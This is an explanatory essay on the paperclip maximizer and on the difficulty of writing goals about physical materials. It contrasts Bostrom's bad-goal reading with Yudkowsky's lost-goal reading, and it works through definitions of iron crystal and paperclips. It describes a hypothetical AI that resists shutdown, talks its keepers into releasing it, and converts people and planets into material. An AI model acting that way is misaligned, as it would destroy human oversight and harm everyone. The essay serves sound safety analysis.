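# The paperclip maximizer and the problem of writing a goal about physical materials

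## The paperclip scenario and its two original meanings

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an extremely capable machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It therefore turns whatever it can reach into paperclips or equipment for making them, and people die in the process, although harming them is not its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both used the example in 2003. It has since become the standard example of how an artificial intelligence could do enormous harm by pursuing a goal that sounds harmless. In a popular video game, *Universal Paperclips*, the player takes the machine's role, and in 2023 OpenAI's offices received thousands of paperclips in an elaborate prank.

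Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw different lessons from the paperclip scenario. Bostrom describes programmers who give a powerful machine a bad goal, while Yudkowsky describes programmers who lose control of the goal, so that the machine ends up with one nobody chose.

### Bostrom's two versions

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, from scientific creativity to social skills. Such a machine would speed up every branch of technology, and it might arrive suddenly, since Bostrom allows that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence could take days. He thinks of it as an agent more than as a tool because it would make its own plans. He uses paperclips to show how unlike ours such an agent's motives could be. A superintelligence might have serving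 humanity as its top goal and no wish to rebel, but it might equally well have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal.

So far the example shows only a possibility. Bostrom returns to it after arguing that the first superintelligence could well have no rivals. It might kill other agents, win them over or block their interference, and even a machine limited to a text interface might persuade its keepers to let it out. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on the top goal its makers chose, and Bostrom wants that goal to be philanthropic. The makers might instead build the machine to serve only themselves. Or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in designing the goal system and give the superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It would convert first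 the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. A subtler mistake could lead to a false utopia, a world that looks good to us now but has permanently lost something people need to flourish.

Bostrom still recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. He expected someone to build it sooner or later and thought it could help against other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

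Eleven years later, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), he gave the story its best-remembered setting. An AI that manages production in a factory receives the final goal of maximizing the manufacture of paperclips, and it converts the Earth and then growing chunks of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, in which an agent covers everything within reach with equipment that serves its goal and destroys humanity's prospects as a side effect. In an interview the same year, he explained why people would not survive. They might switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips.

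### What the machine maximizes

In the 2003 version, the machine fills space with factories, and in the 2014 version, with paperclips. Only the paperclips are a *final goal*, something an agent wants for its own sake. Factories, a supply of iron and staying switched on are *instrumental goals*, which the machine wants only because they help it make paperclips.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows for certain which outcome an action will bring. It can multiply the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome, given the action, and add up the products. The sum is the action's *expected utility*:

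$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, and $U$ is the utility function. A *maximizer* always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose that the utility function counts only paperclips. The machine can keep its present factory, which will certainly yield 1 million clips, or replace it with a new type that has a 50% chance of yielding 3 million and a 50% chance of yielding none. Keeping the factory scores 1 million. Rebuilding scores 0.5 × 3 million + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 million, so the machine rebuilds. A human owner might well prefer the safe million, because an owner also cares about avoiding bankruptcy. Now suppose that rebuilding would poison the nearby town's water. Rebuilding would still score 1.5 million unless illness among the townspeople reduced the number of clips.

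*Paperclip maximizer*, an entry Yudkowsky wrote with others for the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses a slightly more complex function that counts each clip once for every second it lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A million clips that rust away in a year therefore score less than 600,000 that last two years. The agent doesn't have to calculate perfectly, as long as it always prefers, once it has worked out the consequences of two actions, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

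Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is their reply to many people's first reaction, which is that a mind this clever would see how pointless paperclips are. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding means to an end, and more of that skill does not by itself give a mind a better end. Yudkowsky's short statement of the thesis includes a denial of moral internalism, roughly the view that anyone who truly grasps what is right must feel some pull towards doing it. A philosopher who accepts moral internalism and thinks there are moral facts for a machine to grasp therefore has a reason to doubt that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could exist. A companion claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as getting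 resources and avoiding shutdown.

Yudkowsky put both claims to the economist Bryan Caplan and asked which of them he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and he accepted instrumental convergence. He still saw little cause for alarm, since no creature or group is automatically nice, including humanity. He replied that Yudkowsky needed a different premise to reach an alarming conclusion, namely that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found this plausible, but only because many governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose. His logic seems right, because the orthogonality thesis implies only that a paperclip maximizer is possible, not how likely one is. Anyone who wants to use the example as a warning has to explain how a machine would acquire such a goal when its makers wanted nothing of the kind.

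### A bad goal or a lost one

Bostrom attributes the outcome to people writing the wrong goal. In the factory story, somebody asks for paperclips and the AI makes them without limit, at the expense of everything the request left out. Researchers call this *outer misalignment*, which means that the goal designers state or reward is not the one they intended.

In Yudkowsky's version, the makers try to train something useful, perhaps a research AI that obeys human orders safely, and never ask for paperclips. For a while they seem to be succeeding, but training produces a system whose goal differs from the one they trained it on, which is called *inner misalignment*. In a December 2018 tweet, Yudkowsky described the outcome as a utility function that looks "randomly-rolled" from a human point of view and "whose maximum utility per gram happens to be tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip".

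The argument depends on the words "per gram". Suppose the goal is *decomposable*, meaning that its total value is the sum of the separate values of each small region or part. A machine with a limited stock of matter then gets the highest total by finding the arrangement with the most value per gram and making it over and over. If that arrangement is very small, the machine fills space with very small things, and any resemblance to paperclips is a coincidence. The thought experiment assumes that training would leave a machine with a goal of this sort, but why it would is a separate and disputed question.

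In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people still misunderstood the example, and he called the lesson they usually take from it "false and not valuable". In the version he rejects, the first general AI appears in a paperclip factory and mechanically does what its owners intended, but to excess. He finds the setting silly because the most advanced research AI is unlikely to be in a factory. His larger objection is that the story assumes people can make a powerful AI reliably pursue a goal of their choosing, even a foolish one, which he thinks nobody knows how to do.

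Yudkowsky now prefers the name *squiggle maximizer*, meaning a machine that fills space with some tiny pattern of no value to anyone. Editors of the wiki on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, renamed their entry to match. Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon explain in a historical note in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* that many people took the example to be about outer misalignment, but Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant inner misalignment. Some readers objected that the new title merged two ideas under one name, because a machine that makes ordinary paperclips on someone's instructions is not a squiggle maximizer, whatever the history of the term.

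The objectors have a point, because the two stories need different fixes even though both end in equally worthless universes. People can fix a badly written goal by writing a better one, but if training distorts goals, the better one won't help until someone works out how to get it into the machine.

Outside this circle, the bad-goal reading is still common. *Let's make paperclips!*, by the computer scientist Arun, introduces the maximizer as a thought experiment about poorly specified AI, in which someone gives a capable system the single objective of manufacturing paperclips. People who work on the problem have also come to use the term more loosely. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* suggested explaining that the term can mean any AI whose goal is not very close to what humans prefer, if the resulting world would be as worthless to them as one full of paperclips, even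 if the goal is less comprehensible and less stupid than making paperclips.

### Who thought of it first

Yudkowsky's complaint is about the example's *original* meaning, so it matters a little who came up with it and what they wrote at the time.

The earliest known public mention of the paperclip scenario is a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, in a thread titled "who cares if humanity is doomed". He wrote that the hostile AIs he had in mind would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to us only because of our "full moral architectures". Bostrom's paper followed at a conference in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August that year.

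Yudkowsky's message predates Bostrom's paper by less than five months, which is only weak evidence that he thought of the example first. Authors usually submit conference papers well before the event, so Bostrom may have written his around the time of Yudkowsky's message, or earlier. Yudkowsky mentions paperclips without explanation, which could mean that his readers already knew the example or that he made it up on the spot. The two certainly knew of each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, once on whether a confined AI could talk its way out and once on friendliness as a goal, but credits nobody for the paperclips. Perhaps Bostrom thought the example was his own, or too slight to need a credit.

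Yudkowsky said on a podcast in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. In February 2023 he offered $200 for an earlier message in which he remembered describing an AI whose makers lose control of its utility function, which turns out to be most efficiently satisfied by molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody seems to have found such a message, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because searches of the old archives miss messages. One search dated the first discussion of paperclips on SL4, another mailing list, to June 2004, but Yudkowsky (2004) was already arguing about them there on 15 February, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*.

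Editors of the Alignment Forum's wiki have twice changed whom they credit with the first description of the paperclip maximizer. The edit history of the page, then titled *Paperclip maximizer*, shows that they credited Bostrom (2003), then conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and then Yudkowsky's message on the Extropians list. Conversations would explain rather well why the dates are so close, but nobody can check that account.

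The surviving texts do not settle the intended meaning either. The messages of March 2003 and February 2004 do not contain the story of a goal lost in training. The first makes the same point as the orthogonality thesis. The second was a reply to Keith Henson, a fellow list member, who had suggested that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky replied that none of this matters to a mind that wants only paperclips, and that anyone who wants something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". If anything, that remark fits the bad-goal reading. Two short messages on other subjects prove little about what he had in mind, and his later accounts agree with one another, but the claim about the original lesson still rests mostly on his memory. Bostrom's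 wording of 2003 is also broader than the factory story of 2014, since "a big mistake in designing its goal system" could mean that the programmers wrote down the wrong goal or that their design failed to preserve the right one.

Neither of them was the first to imagine a machine that wrecks the world for a narrow task. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, credit an older example to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. He suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about how the prime numbers are spread out, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Minsky's machine takes the planet for the same instrumental reasons as Bostrom's, but its final goal is an answer, so it could in principle stop once it had one. The paperclip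 maximizer's final goal is to have as much matter as possible in a particular form, which gives it no point at which to stop.

### Why paperclips

Multicore and colleagues say that paperclips were chosen because they are dull. Nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer, and people associate little danger or emotion with paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. When a goal is noble, readers' sympathy for it can obscure the problem. A machine that instantly vaporized all humans would have eliminated cancer, but readers may be tempted to treat that outcome as a blunder on the way to something good. They may be just as charitable when the goal stands in for human welfare, as with the AI Yudkowsky described in 2008 that pursues smiles and ends up tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Readers have no such sympathy for paperclips, so they can easily see that the harm comes from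 how hard the machine pursues its goal and how much the goal leaves out.

People order paperclips from factories, so the example readily suggests the factory story that Yudkowsky dislikes. It is also easy to dismiss, because readers who conclude, rightly, that no company will release a superintelligence to make paperclips may also conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Neither author predicts literal paperclips. Bostrom has said that he does not expect the scenario as such to happen, and Yudkowsky's molecular clips stand for whatever pattern an unintended goal happens to reward.

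The paperclip example is more useful as an exercise than as a forecast. The exercise is to write a goal about physical matter for a very capable optimizer, then check what the optimizer would do with it. Consider two goals, maximizing the amount of iron in crystal form and maximizing the number of paperclips. Although a paperclip is mostly iron and solid iron is ordinarily crystalline, an optimizer that took these goals literally would build a different world for each. A physicist can describe an iron crystal by its atoms and their positions, but what counts as a paperclip depends partly on what people do with paper. Bostrom's lesson concerns whether anyone can state either goal so that the machine makes the intended thing and leaves the rest of the world intact. Yudkowsky's concerns the problem of building a machine that pursues a satisfactory goal once someone has written one.

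## Defining the thing to be made: iron crystals and paperclips

Before a maximizer can pursue either goal, somebody has to write down a rule for what counts as iron crystal or as a paperclip.

### The diamond definition

The model for a fully specified physical goal is *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which asks for a program that would make about as much diamond as physics allows if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Yudkowsky picked diamond because it has a short physical definition, so a team that failed could not blame a vague goal, as it could if it were trying to build a machine that gives people good lives. He still considers the problem extremely hard.

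In his definition, a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. It counts while it has covalent bonds (the kind in which atoms share electrons) with exactly four other carbon atoms. The value of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this condition:

$$U = \sum_{i} \int c_i(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Here $i$ runs over all carbon atoms, and $c_i$ is 1 while atom $i$ has its four carbon neighbours and 0 otherwise. The time $\tau$ is what a clock travelling with the atom would show. Moving clocks disagree under relativity, but measuring time this way gives every observer the same total.

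The definition has to specify both carbon and four neighbours. Silicon, germanium and tin also form the four-neighbour pattern, as a blog of the American Mathematical Society points out, so the pattern alone would not pick out diamond. An early version of Yudkowsky's text had "three" instead of "four", which a reader named Malcolm Ocean queried. The uncorrected goal would have specified graphite, in which each carbon atom has exactly three carbon neighbours.

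Even the corrected version gets some odd cases wrong. Diamondoids are tiny cages of carbon and hydrogen with the same atomic structure as diamond, according to *Diamondoids* (2014), a factsheet from the SLAC physics laboratory. The smallest are single cages of ten carbon atoms (SLAC, 2016). Each of the ten has at least one hydrogen neighbour, so none of them counts as diamond. The definition also wrongly counts the central carbon atom of neopentane, a flammable gas, because that atom has four carbon neighbours.

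Yudkowsky tolerates errors like these. He leaves the exact meaning of "bound" to the reader and accepts any precise definition whose highest-scoring arrangement people would accept as diamond. Neopentane does no harm by that standard, because only one in five of its carbon atoms counts, compared with nearly all of them in a large diamond. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about. If he is right, the difficulty lies in what comes after the definition.

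### The same definition for iron

Iron is easy to define in the same way. Any nucleus with 26 protons counts as an iron atom. Because iron is a metal, its outer electrons move through the whole piece and there are no separate bonds to count, so the rule has to use distances. In solid iron at room temperature, each atom sits at the centre of a cube with other atoms at its eight corners, about 0.248 nanometres away. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) The next six atoms are about 0.287 nanometres away, so a natural cutoff is 0.267 nanometres, about halfway between the two distances.

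An iron atom counts while exactly eight other iron nuclei lie within 0.267 nanometres of it, near the corners of a cube around it. The formula is the same as for diamond, except that $c_i$ uses this new test. The rule must mention the cube because some atoms in molten iron will briefly have eight others within the cutoff. Atoms in a solid also vibrate, so the rule should use their average positions over a few trillionths of a second. A gram of iron contains about 1.1 × 10²² atoms, and would score about 3.4 × 10²⁹ atom-seconds if it stayed a good crystal for a year.

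The easiest of the remaining choices is how to treat isotopes, which are atoms with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. About 92% of natural iron is iron-56, and the rest is three other stable isotopes. The diamond definition ignores neutrons, and the iron definition can do the same. But if "amount" means mass, an iron-58 atom would count for about 7% more than an iron-54 atom.

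The choice of crystal form matters far more. Above 912 °C, each iron atom has twelve nearest neighbours instead of eight, and above 1,394 °C it has eight again until the iron melts at 1,538 °C. A rule that counts only the eight-neighbour form therefore excludes a bar at 1,000 °C, although any metallurgist would call it crystalline. High pressure also produces a twelve-neighbour form, which the iron in the Earth's solid inner core probably has, though geophysicists still debate this. If so, the rule also excludes the largest store of crystalline iron on the planet. Physicists expect the outermost crust of a neutron star to consist largely of iron nuclei in the eight-neighbour pattern, up to a hundred times closer together than in ordinary iron. The rule would count them unless it specified the spacing. Whoever writes the goal can keep the narrow rule, list the other forms as well, or accept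 any regular repeating arrangement.

Real crystals also have flaws. Where one atom is missing, its eight neighbours have only seven neighbours each, so none of the eight count. Replacing an iron atom with a nickel atom has the same effect. If nickel took 1% of the sites at random, the chance that all eight neighbours of an iron atom were iron would be 0.99⁸, or about 92%, so a 1% impurity would lower the remaining iron's score by nearly 8%. An author who finds this too harsh could give an eighth of a point for each iron neighbour, up to eight neighbours. A missing atom would then lower its neighbours' combined score by only one point, but almost any dense lump of iron, even molten iron, would score something.

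Other flaws lower the crystal score by less. Metals contain dislocations, which are lines along which the repeating pattern is out of step. A Gizmodo article on swordmaking, which uses a paperclip as its example, explains that dislocations on their own make steel easier to bend, while dislocations that cross block each other and make it harder. Bending a wire creates more of them, so making a paperclip slightly lowers its iron's crystal score. Most iron also consists of small crystals, or grains, at different angles to one another, and atoms on the boundaries between grains usually fail the test. So do atoms on the outer surface, which have too few neighbours. Fewer than one atom in a thousand is on the surface of a cube of iron a micrometre across, compared with about one in twelve for a cube ten nanometres across.

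Finally, paperclips are usually made of steel, an alloy of iron and carbon (Devereaux 2020, *Collections*). Crystalline iron dissolves hardly any carbon at room temperature. In slowly cooled steel, nearly all the carbon is in cementite, a compound with three iron atoms to each carbon atom and its own crystal structure. Steel with 0.2% carbon by weight is about 3% cementite, so about 97% of its iron atoms can still count as part of an iron crystal.

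An author can answer each of these questions with a number or a list, without knowing what iron is for. Apart from the choice of crystal forms, most of the answers change the score of an ordinary lump of iron by a few percent or less.

### Trying to define a paperclip

The utility function in *Paperclip maximizer* leaves the word "paperclip" undefined. In an online discussion about how hard it would be to build such a machine, one participant thought the definition was trivial, because the machine only needed a shape to copy and a hundred bytes would describe it. Another replied that a clip's size, density, molecular structure and ability to hold sheets of paper might all matter, and that even shape is not a basic attribute of the universe that a machine would understand from the start.

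Someone then supplied a recipe for a paperclip. It starts with a wire 10 cm long and 1 mm thick, made of iron with 0.2% carbon. The stretches from 2 to 2.5 cm, from 2.75 to 3.25 cm and from 5.25 to 5.75 cm are bent into half-circles, all in the same direction, so that the wire spirals inwards.

Following this exactly does not produce a paperclip. Each half-circle uses half a centimetre of wire, so all three have the same width, about 3.2 mm. Two half-turns of equal width in the same direction bring the wire back to the line it started on. Only a quarter of a centimetre of straight wire separates the first two bends, so the wire runs into its own first leg. A flat spiral needs bends of different widths. A person with pliers would adjust the lengths, probably without much thought, because they know what a paperclip looks like.

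An engineering drawing would fix the slip, but other gaps would remain. For example, the recipe doesn't mention heat treatment, and Gizmodo notes that a slowly cooled paperclip comes out softer. Even with the right shape, size and alloy, a clip soft enough to stay open after being opened would hardly grip anything.

Another proposal defined paperclips by example rather than by description. A program would search a million paperclips from different manufacturers for the 10,000 that are most alike. Any object would count as a paperclip if it is closer to some member of this group than another member is, on every dimension of comparison. The proposal's author thought this definition required no human values.

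Factory clips form a real cluster, so the boundary would not be arbitrary. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* argues that a category has to capture some statistical structure in the world, but that there can be more than one such structure. Sailors can reasonably group dolphins with fish because both live in water, while most modern biologists have little use for a word that covers dolphins and guppies. Paperclips also fall into different groups depending on whether the program compares weight, colour, springiness or date of manufacture, so somebody has to choose which properties to use.

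Another participant asked about staples, which are also thin pieces of shaped metal that people make and use to hold sheets together. The participant also asked whether a one-pound figurine of a paperclip is a paperclip, and whether it matters if its owner uses it as a paperweight. In this participant's view, paperclips seem easy to define because we assume that few of the differences between candidates matter and that it is obvious which ones do. Those assumptions depend on human values.

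Two more useful test cases are a wire bent into the standard shape in a world that has never had paper, and a clip too small to see, say a hundredth of a millimetre long.

| What makes it a paperclip | Staple | One-pound figurine | Bent wire, no paper in the world | Clip too small to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shape, size and alloy | No | No | Yes | No |
| Closeness to 10,000 factory clips | No | No | Yes | No, if size is a dimension |
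| Ability to hold sheets together | Yes | No | Only if imaginary paper counts | No |
| Maker meant it to hold sheets together | Yes | No | No | Depends on the maker |

Most people would probably reject the staple, the figurine and the tiny clip, and hesitate over the bent wire. The recipe and the cluster match these judgments best. But they exclude the tiny clip only because of a size limit, and whoever set the limit knew that such a clip is useless because its length is only a tenth of the thickness of an ordinary sheet of paper.

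Defining clips by what they do uses that knowledge explicitly, but it also counts staples as clips. If the wording is "keeps papers together", the figurine also counts whenever it sits on a pile of letters. Keith Henson's route from paperclips to magnetic media shows how broadly a definition by function can apply.

To exclude staples, the rule could require that the maker meant to produce a paperclip, but then the definition would be circular. It would also depend on the maker's mind. Once the maximizer is running, it is the maker, so its microscopic wires would count as paperclips if it sincerely regarded them as paperclips.

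### Measuring stuff and counting things

The two goals differ partly in that one concerns stuff and the other concerns things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions* (2012) lists iron, along with wood, water and hydrogen, among the clearest examples of stuff. The philosopher Tyler Burge observed in 1975 that people measure stuff and count things. Stuff is cumulative, meaning that two portions of water together make a portion of water, whereas two cars do not make a car. It is also dissective, meaning that half of some water is water, whereas half a flower is not a flower.

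Sawing an iron crystal in two barely changes the total score, because only the atoms on the new surfaces count differently, whereas sawing a paperclip in two reduces the count from one to zero.

Even stuff can't be divided forever and remain the same kind of stuff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Mass Expressions* points out that oxygen is part of water without being water, and a table leg is part of some furniture without being furniture. The smallest possible iron crystal has nine atoms, one in the middle of a cube formed by the other eight, because no smaller group contains an atom that passes the test.

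The same entry discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Terence Parsons. Suppose that all wood is in furniture and all furniture is wooden. The wood and the furniture would then seem to be the same thing, but the furniture might be varied while the wood was all alike. One reply is that they were never identical, since breaking up the furniture destroys it and leaves the wood. Now suppose that all iron is in paperclips and every paperclip is pure iron. A goal about paperclips and a goal about iron crystals would then concern the same atoms, but if someone straightened all the clips, the number of paperclips would fall to zero and the amount of iron crystal would hardly change.

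Counting paperclips requires deciding what makes one thing. If a paperclip loses a single atom, what remains is still a paperclip, and it was already there before the atom left. A clip of the recipe's dimensions has about 7 × 10²¹ atoms, so it contains at least that many overlapping clip-shaped objects, each of which leaves out a different atom. Philosophers call this the problem of the many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an upper limit for the whole cosmos: $n$ basic particles could make up as many as $2^n - 1$ things. Whoever writes a paperclip goal therefore has to specify that overlapping clips count once, and then decide how many clips there are in a long wire that has been bent into a thousand of them but not cut apart. The iron definition avoids these problems because it counts nuclei, and no two nuclei share a part.

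Paperclips would still be separate objects if the goal described them with a mass noun. "Luggage" is a mass noun in English, as *The Logic of Mass Expressions* notes, but the French *bagage* is a count noun, even though both words can describe the same suitcases. A machine told to make "as much stationery as possible" would still need a way to determine what counts as one envelope.

Still, countability can't be why paperclips are so hard to define. Physicists define electrons without trouble, even though electrons are countable. Beer is a substance rather than a countable object, but it is hard to define because what qualifies as beer depends on brewers, drinkers and in some countries the law.

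### Natural kinds and artifact kinds

Beer and paperclips are both categories that people made up. A *natural kind*, by contrast, is roughly a grouping that follows divisions in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts grouping all samples of zinc, which is natural, with grouping Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. Chemical elements are the favourite examples of natural kinds because the atomic number, the number of protons, is enough to identify each one.

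Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, relates this to the history of chemistry and argues that atomic number determines what the names of elements refer to. He finds compounds harder because a substance like water is so complex and varied at the molecular level that "water is H₂O" seems false on some interpretations. Iron crystal poses a similar problem. An atom is iron if its atomic number is 26, but nearly all the awkward choices in defining the crystal concern how the atoms are arranged.

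Paperclips belong to an *artifact kind*. On the standard philosophical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* traces back to Aristotle, an artifact is something that somebody made intentionally, by modifying materials, for a purpose. If a scrapyard crusher happened to bend a piece of wire into a perfect paperclip, the result would not be an artifact by this definition. This would be true even if it matched a factory clip atom for atom, so no examination of the wire could reveal the difference.

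The philosopher Juvshik writes that this dependence on intentions seems so plausible that philosophers often take it as their starting point. *Produced to Use* describes how focusing on function has led some philosophers to hold that functions are the essences of artifacts. Either view is a problem for a goal about matter, because neither the maker's intention nor the object's function is a physical property of the metal.

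The standard definition also leaves some cases unclear. Suppose someone brings a shell home from the beach and uses it as a paperweight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether carrying it home counts as modifying it, and if not, whether washing or polishing it would. The anthropologist Dan Sperber concluded from such cases that nobody can usefully define "artifact" as a theoretical term. The philosopher Randall Dipert distinguished instruments, which people use as they find them; tools, which people have modified; and artifacts, which are tools meant to be recognized as tools. A paperclip with the familiar double loop is an artifact even in Dipert's strict sense, but a maximizer would need to know who is supposed to recognize it as a tool.

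Some philosophers would dispute so sharp a contrast between paperclips and iron. Guengoer (2023) reports the view that certain artifact kinds have a nature independent of anyone's mind, much as natural kinds do. If paperclips were such a kind, an investigator could in principle discover what makes something a paperclip without asking anyone, though the answer might well include the history of clips as well as their shape. The contrast may also overstate how sharply natural kinds are defined. Muhammad Khalidi has described widely accepted kinds in chemistry and biology with fuzzy membership, and allows human interests some influence over where scientists draw the lines.

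The contrast is therefore one of degree, but it is large. Leaving out the twelve-neighbour forms of iron reflects somebody's interests, but once the rule excludes them, anyone with the right instruments can check a lump of metal without asking who made it or why.

### How small a piece one can test

The same difference affects whether a goal is decomposable into separate values for small parts. For regions of space, this means

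$$U = \sum_{r} u(r)$$

where $r$ runs over the regions and $u(r)$ depends only on what is in region $r$. A goal can also be decomposable over time, if its value adds up from one moment to the next, as atom-seconds do.

Iron crystal is decomposable over very small regions. A cube one nanometre on a side holds about 85 iron atoms. An inspector could work out the cube's score knowing only the positions of the nuclei inside it and in a surrounding border about a quarter of a nanometre wide. The border is needed because some atoms in the cube have neighbours just outside it.

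The same inspector could learn almost nothing about paperclips from such a cube, because a cubic nanometre of a steel clip looks like a cubic nanometre of a steel bridge. To recognize the shape, the inspector needs to see a region a few centimetres across. To tell whether the clip is in use, the inspector needs a region that also includes some paper and probably a desk. If the maker's intention matters, the inspector also has to know what happened years earlier in a factory or in somebody's mind.

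The *number* of paperclips is still a sum, because the inspector can judge each clip separately and add up the results. But the sum can't be broken down further than whole clips, and it works only while the definition includes only physical properties. If the definition adds "in a world where somebody uses paper", the value of every clip depends on something outside it.

### When a narrow definition is good enough

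The defenders of the simple recipe had a good answer to the objection about staples and figurines. They had promised only an easily described set of objects that everyone would call paperclips, not a complete definition. A narrow rule has many false negatives, meaning real paperclips it leaves out, such as brass and plastic ones. These omissions don't matter, because everyone would agree that a machine that fills the universe with one standard model of steel clip is a paperclip maximizer.

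This seems right for paperclips, and it also justifies the eight-neighbour rule for iron. But it works only if everything inside the boundary is acceptable. The clip that was too soft to grip paper was inside the boundary because nobody had thought to exclude it.

A narrow boundary drawn around good examples might keep such things out. Christiano (2016) discusses a plan like this, in which an AI has to make a safe burrito after seeing a few good ones. People may hope that the AI will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases in the way they intended, which Christiano thinks is hopeless. Or they may define a burrito as whatever some checking process would accept, given enough time, and hope that the AI makes no mistakes about what the process would accept. For paperclips, the checker could be a panel of office workers. They would reject the soft clips, but only because they know what clips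 are for, so the definition would again depend on human purposes.

The narrow approach also works only if nobody minds what happens to the things outside the boundary. One participant in the paperclip discussion illustrated this by applying the clustering proposal to human beings, so that a person would be defined by closeness to the 10,000 most similar people in a sample of a million from different continents. A defender of the narrow approach had no objection, provided that nobody used the result to show that someone was *not* a person. A maximizer would not need to show that, because anything outside its definition adds nothing to its score and still contains atoms it can use. People left out of the definition could therefore be used as raw material, which is a much worse loss than the few brass paperclips that a narrow definition of paperclips would leave out.

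## What a maximizer would build under each definition

The Earth's iron is a convenient supply for comparing the two goals. *The Elemental Abundances (with Uncertainties) of the Most Earth-like Planet* (2017) puts iron at 31.2% of the planet's mass, give or take one percentage point, and the planet's mass at 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg. That makes about 1.9 × 10²⁴ kg of iron. At 9.3 × 10⁻²³ grams per atom, this is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ atoms.

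Almost none of this iron counts under either definition today. About 86% of it is in the core, which starts 2,900 km below the surface. The core is molten except for a solid centre, which holds a twentieth of the core's mass and probably has the wrong crystal form. Most of the remaining iron is bound to oxygen in rock. A maximizer of either kind would therefore have to decide what to make from the iron.

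### Counting favours the smallest thing that counts

If every paperclip weighs a gram, the Earth's iron makes about 2 × 10²⁷ of them. But a definition by shape alone sets no minimum weight. For a stock of mass $M$ and clips of mass $m$, the number of clips is

$$N = \frac{M}{m}$$

so halving the mass of a clip doubles the score. A clip of a million atoms, in the proportions of the recipe with the 10 cm wire, would be a wire about 5 nanometres thick and half a micrometre long. The same iron makes 2 × 10⁴³ of these, or 10¹⁶ times as many.

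Yudkowsky expects squiggles to be tiny because, under a wide variety of goals, "each thing scores one point", so the machine makes each thing as small as it can be and still count. He compares this to people buying cookies for a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars, because overspending on one pleasure leaves less for the next. He treats the small size as a likely guess, and the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it. When someone asked how likely an uncontrolled superintelligence was to spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles, he said perhaps one in four, but added that he had never thought about the question before and could be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

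A half-joking online essay about maximizing paperclips argued that small clips would not last. The smallest would be a wire one atom thick, and a single displaced atom would break it. Planet-sized clips would last much longer, but their own gravity would crush them. The essay's guess, made without a calculation, was that the largest clip able to keep its shape would be about the size of Australia. Ordinary clips had a similar problem, because enough of them in one place would form a planet with a molten core. The essay concluded that nobody can truly maximize paperclips, and that readers could therefore dismiss Bostrom's thought experiment.

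The obstacles are real, but the essay's conclusion doesn't follow from them. One reader replied that we can use the limits on how small, large or durable a clip can be to work out what the maximum looks like. Another compared the essay to an argument that Napoleon's plan to conquer Europe made no sense because nobody had completely defined Europe and it would not stay conquered, which would not have saved anyone from his army.

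Fragility is also a weaker reason to make large clips than the essay supposes. A gram of iron makes about 10¹⁶ clips of a million atoms each. Under the function that counts each clip once for every second it lasts, these clips would need to last only three seconds each to match a one-gram clip that lasts a billion years. The machine can also reuse their atoms when they break. The best size is the point at which shrinking the clips further would lose more through shorter lifetimes and extra repairs than it would gain through greater numbers. Nobody has calculated this size, but it is very unlikely to be near a gram.

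### How extra clauses move the optimum

An author who dislikes this result can add a clause to the definition, but the machine will then make whatever barely satisfies the new definition. The table gives the lightest object that would qualify under each of several versions, and how many of them the Earth's iron would make.

| What the rule requires | Lightest object that passes | Number from Earth's iron |
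|---|---|---|
| Clip shape only | A bent chain of perhaps 100 atoms | 2 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Clip shape, at least a million atoms | A wire 5 nanometres thick | 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Clip shape, wire 10 cm long | A chain of 400 million atoms, one atom thick | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
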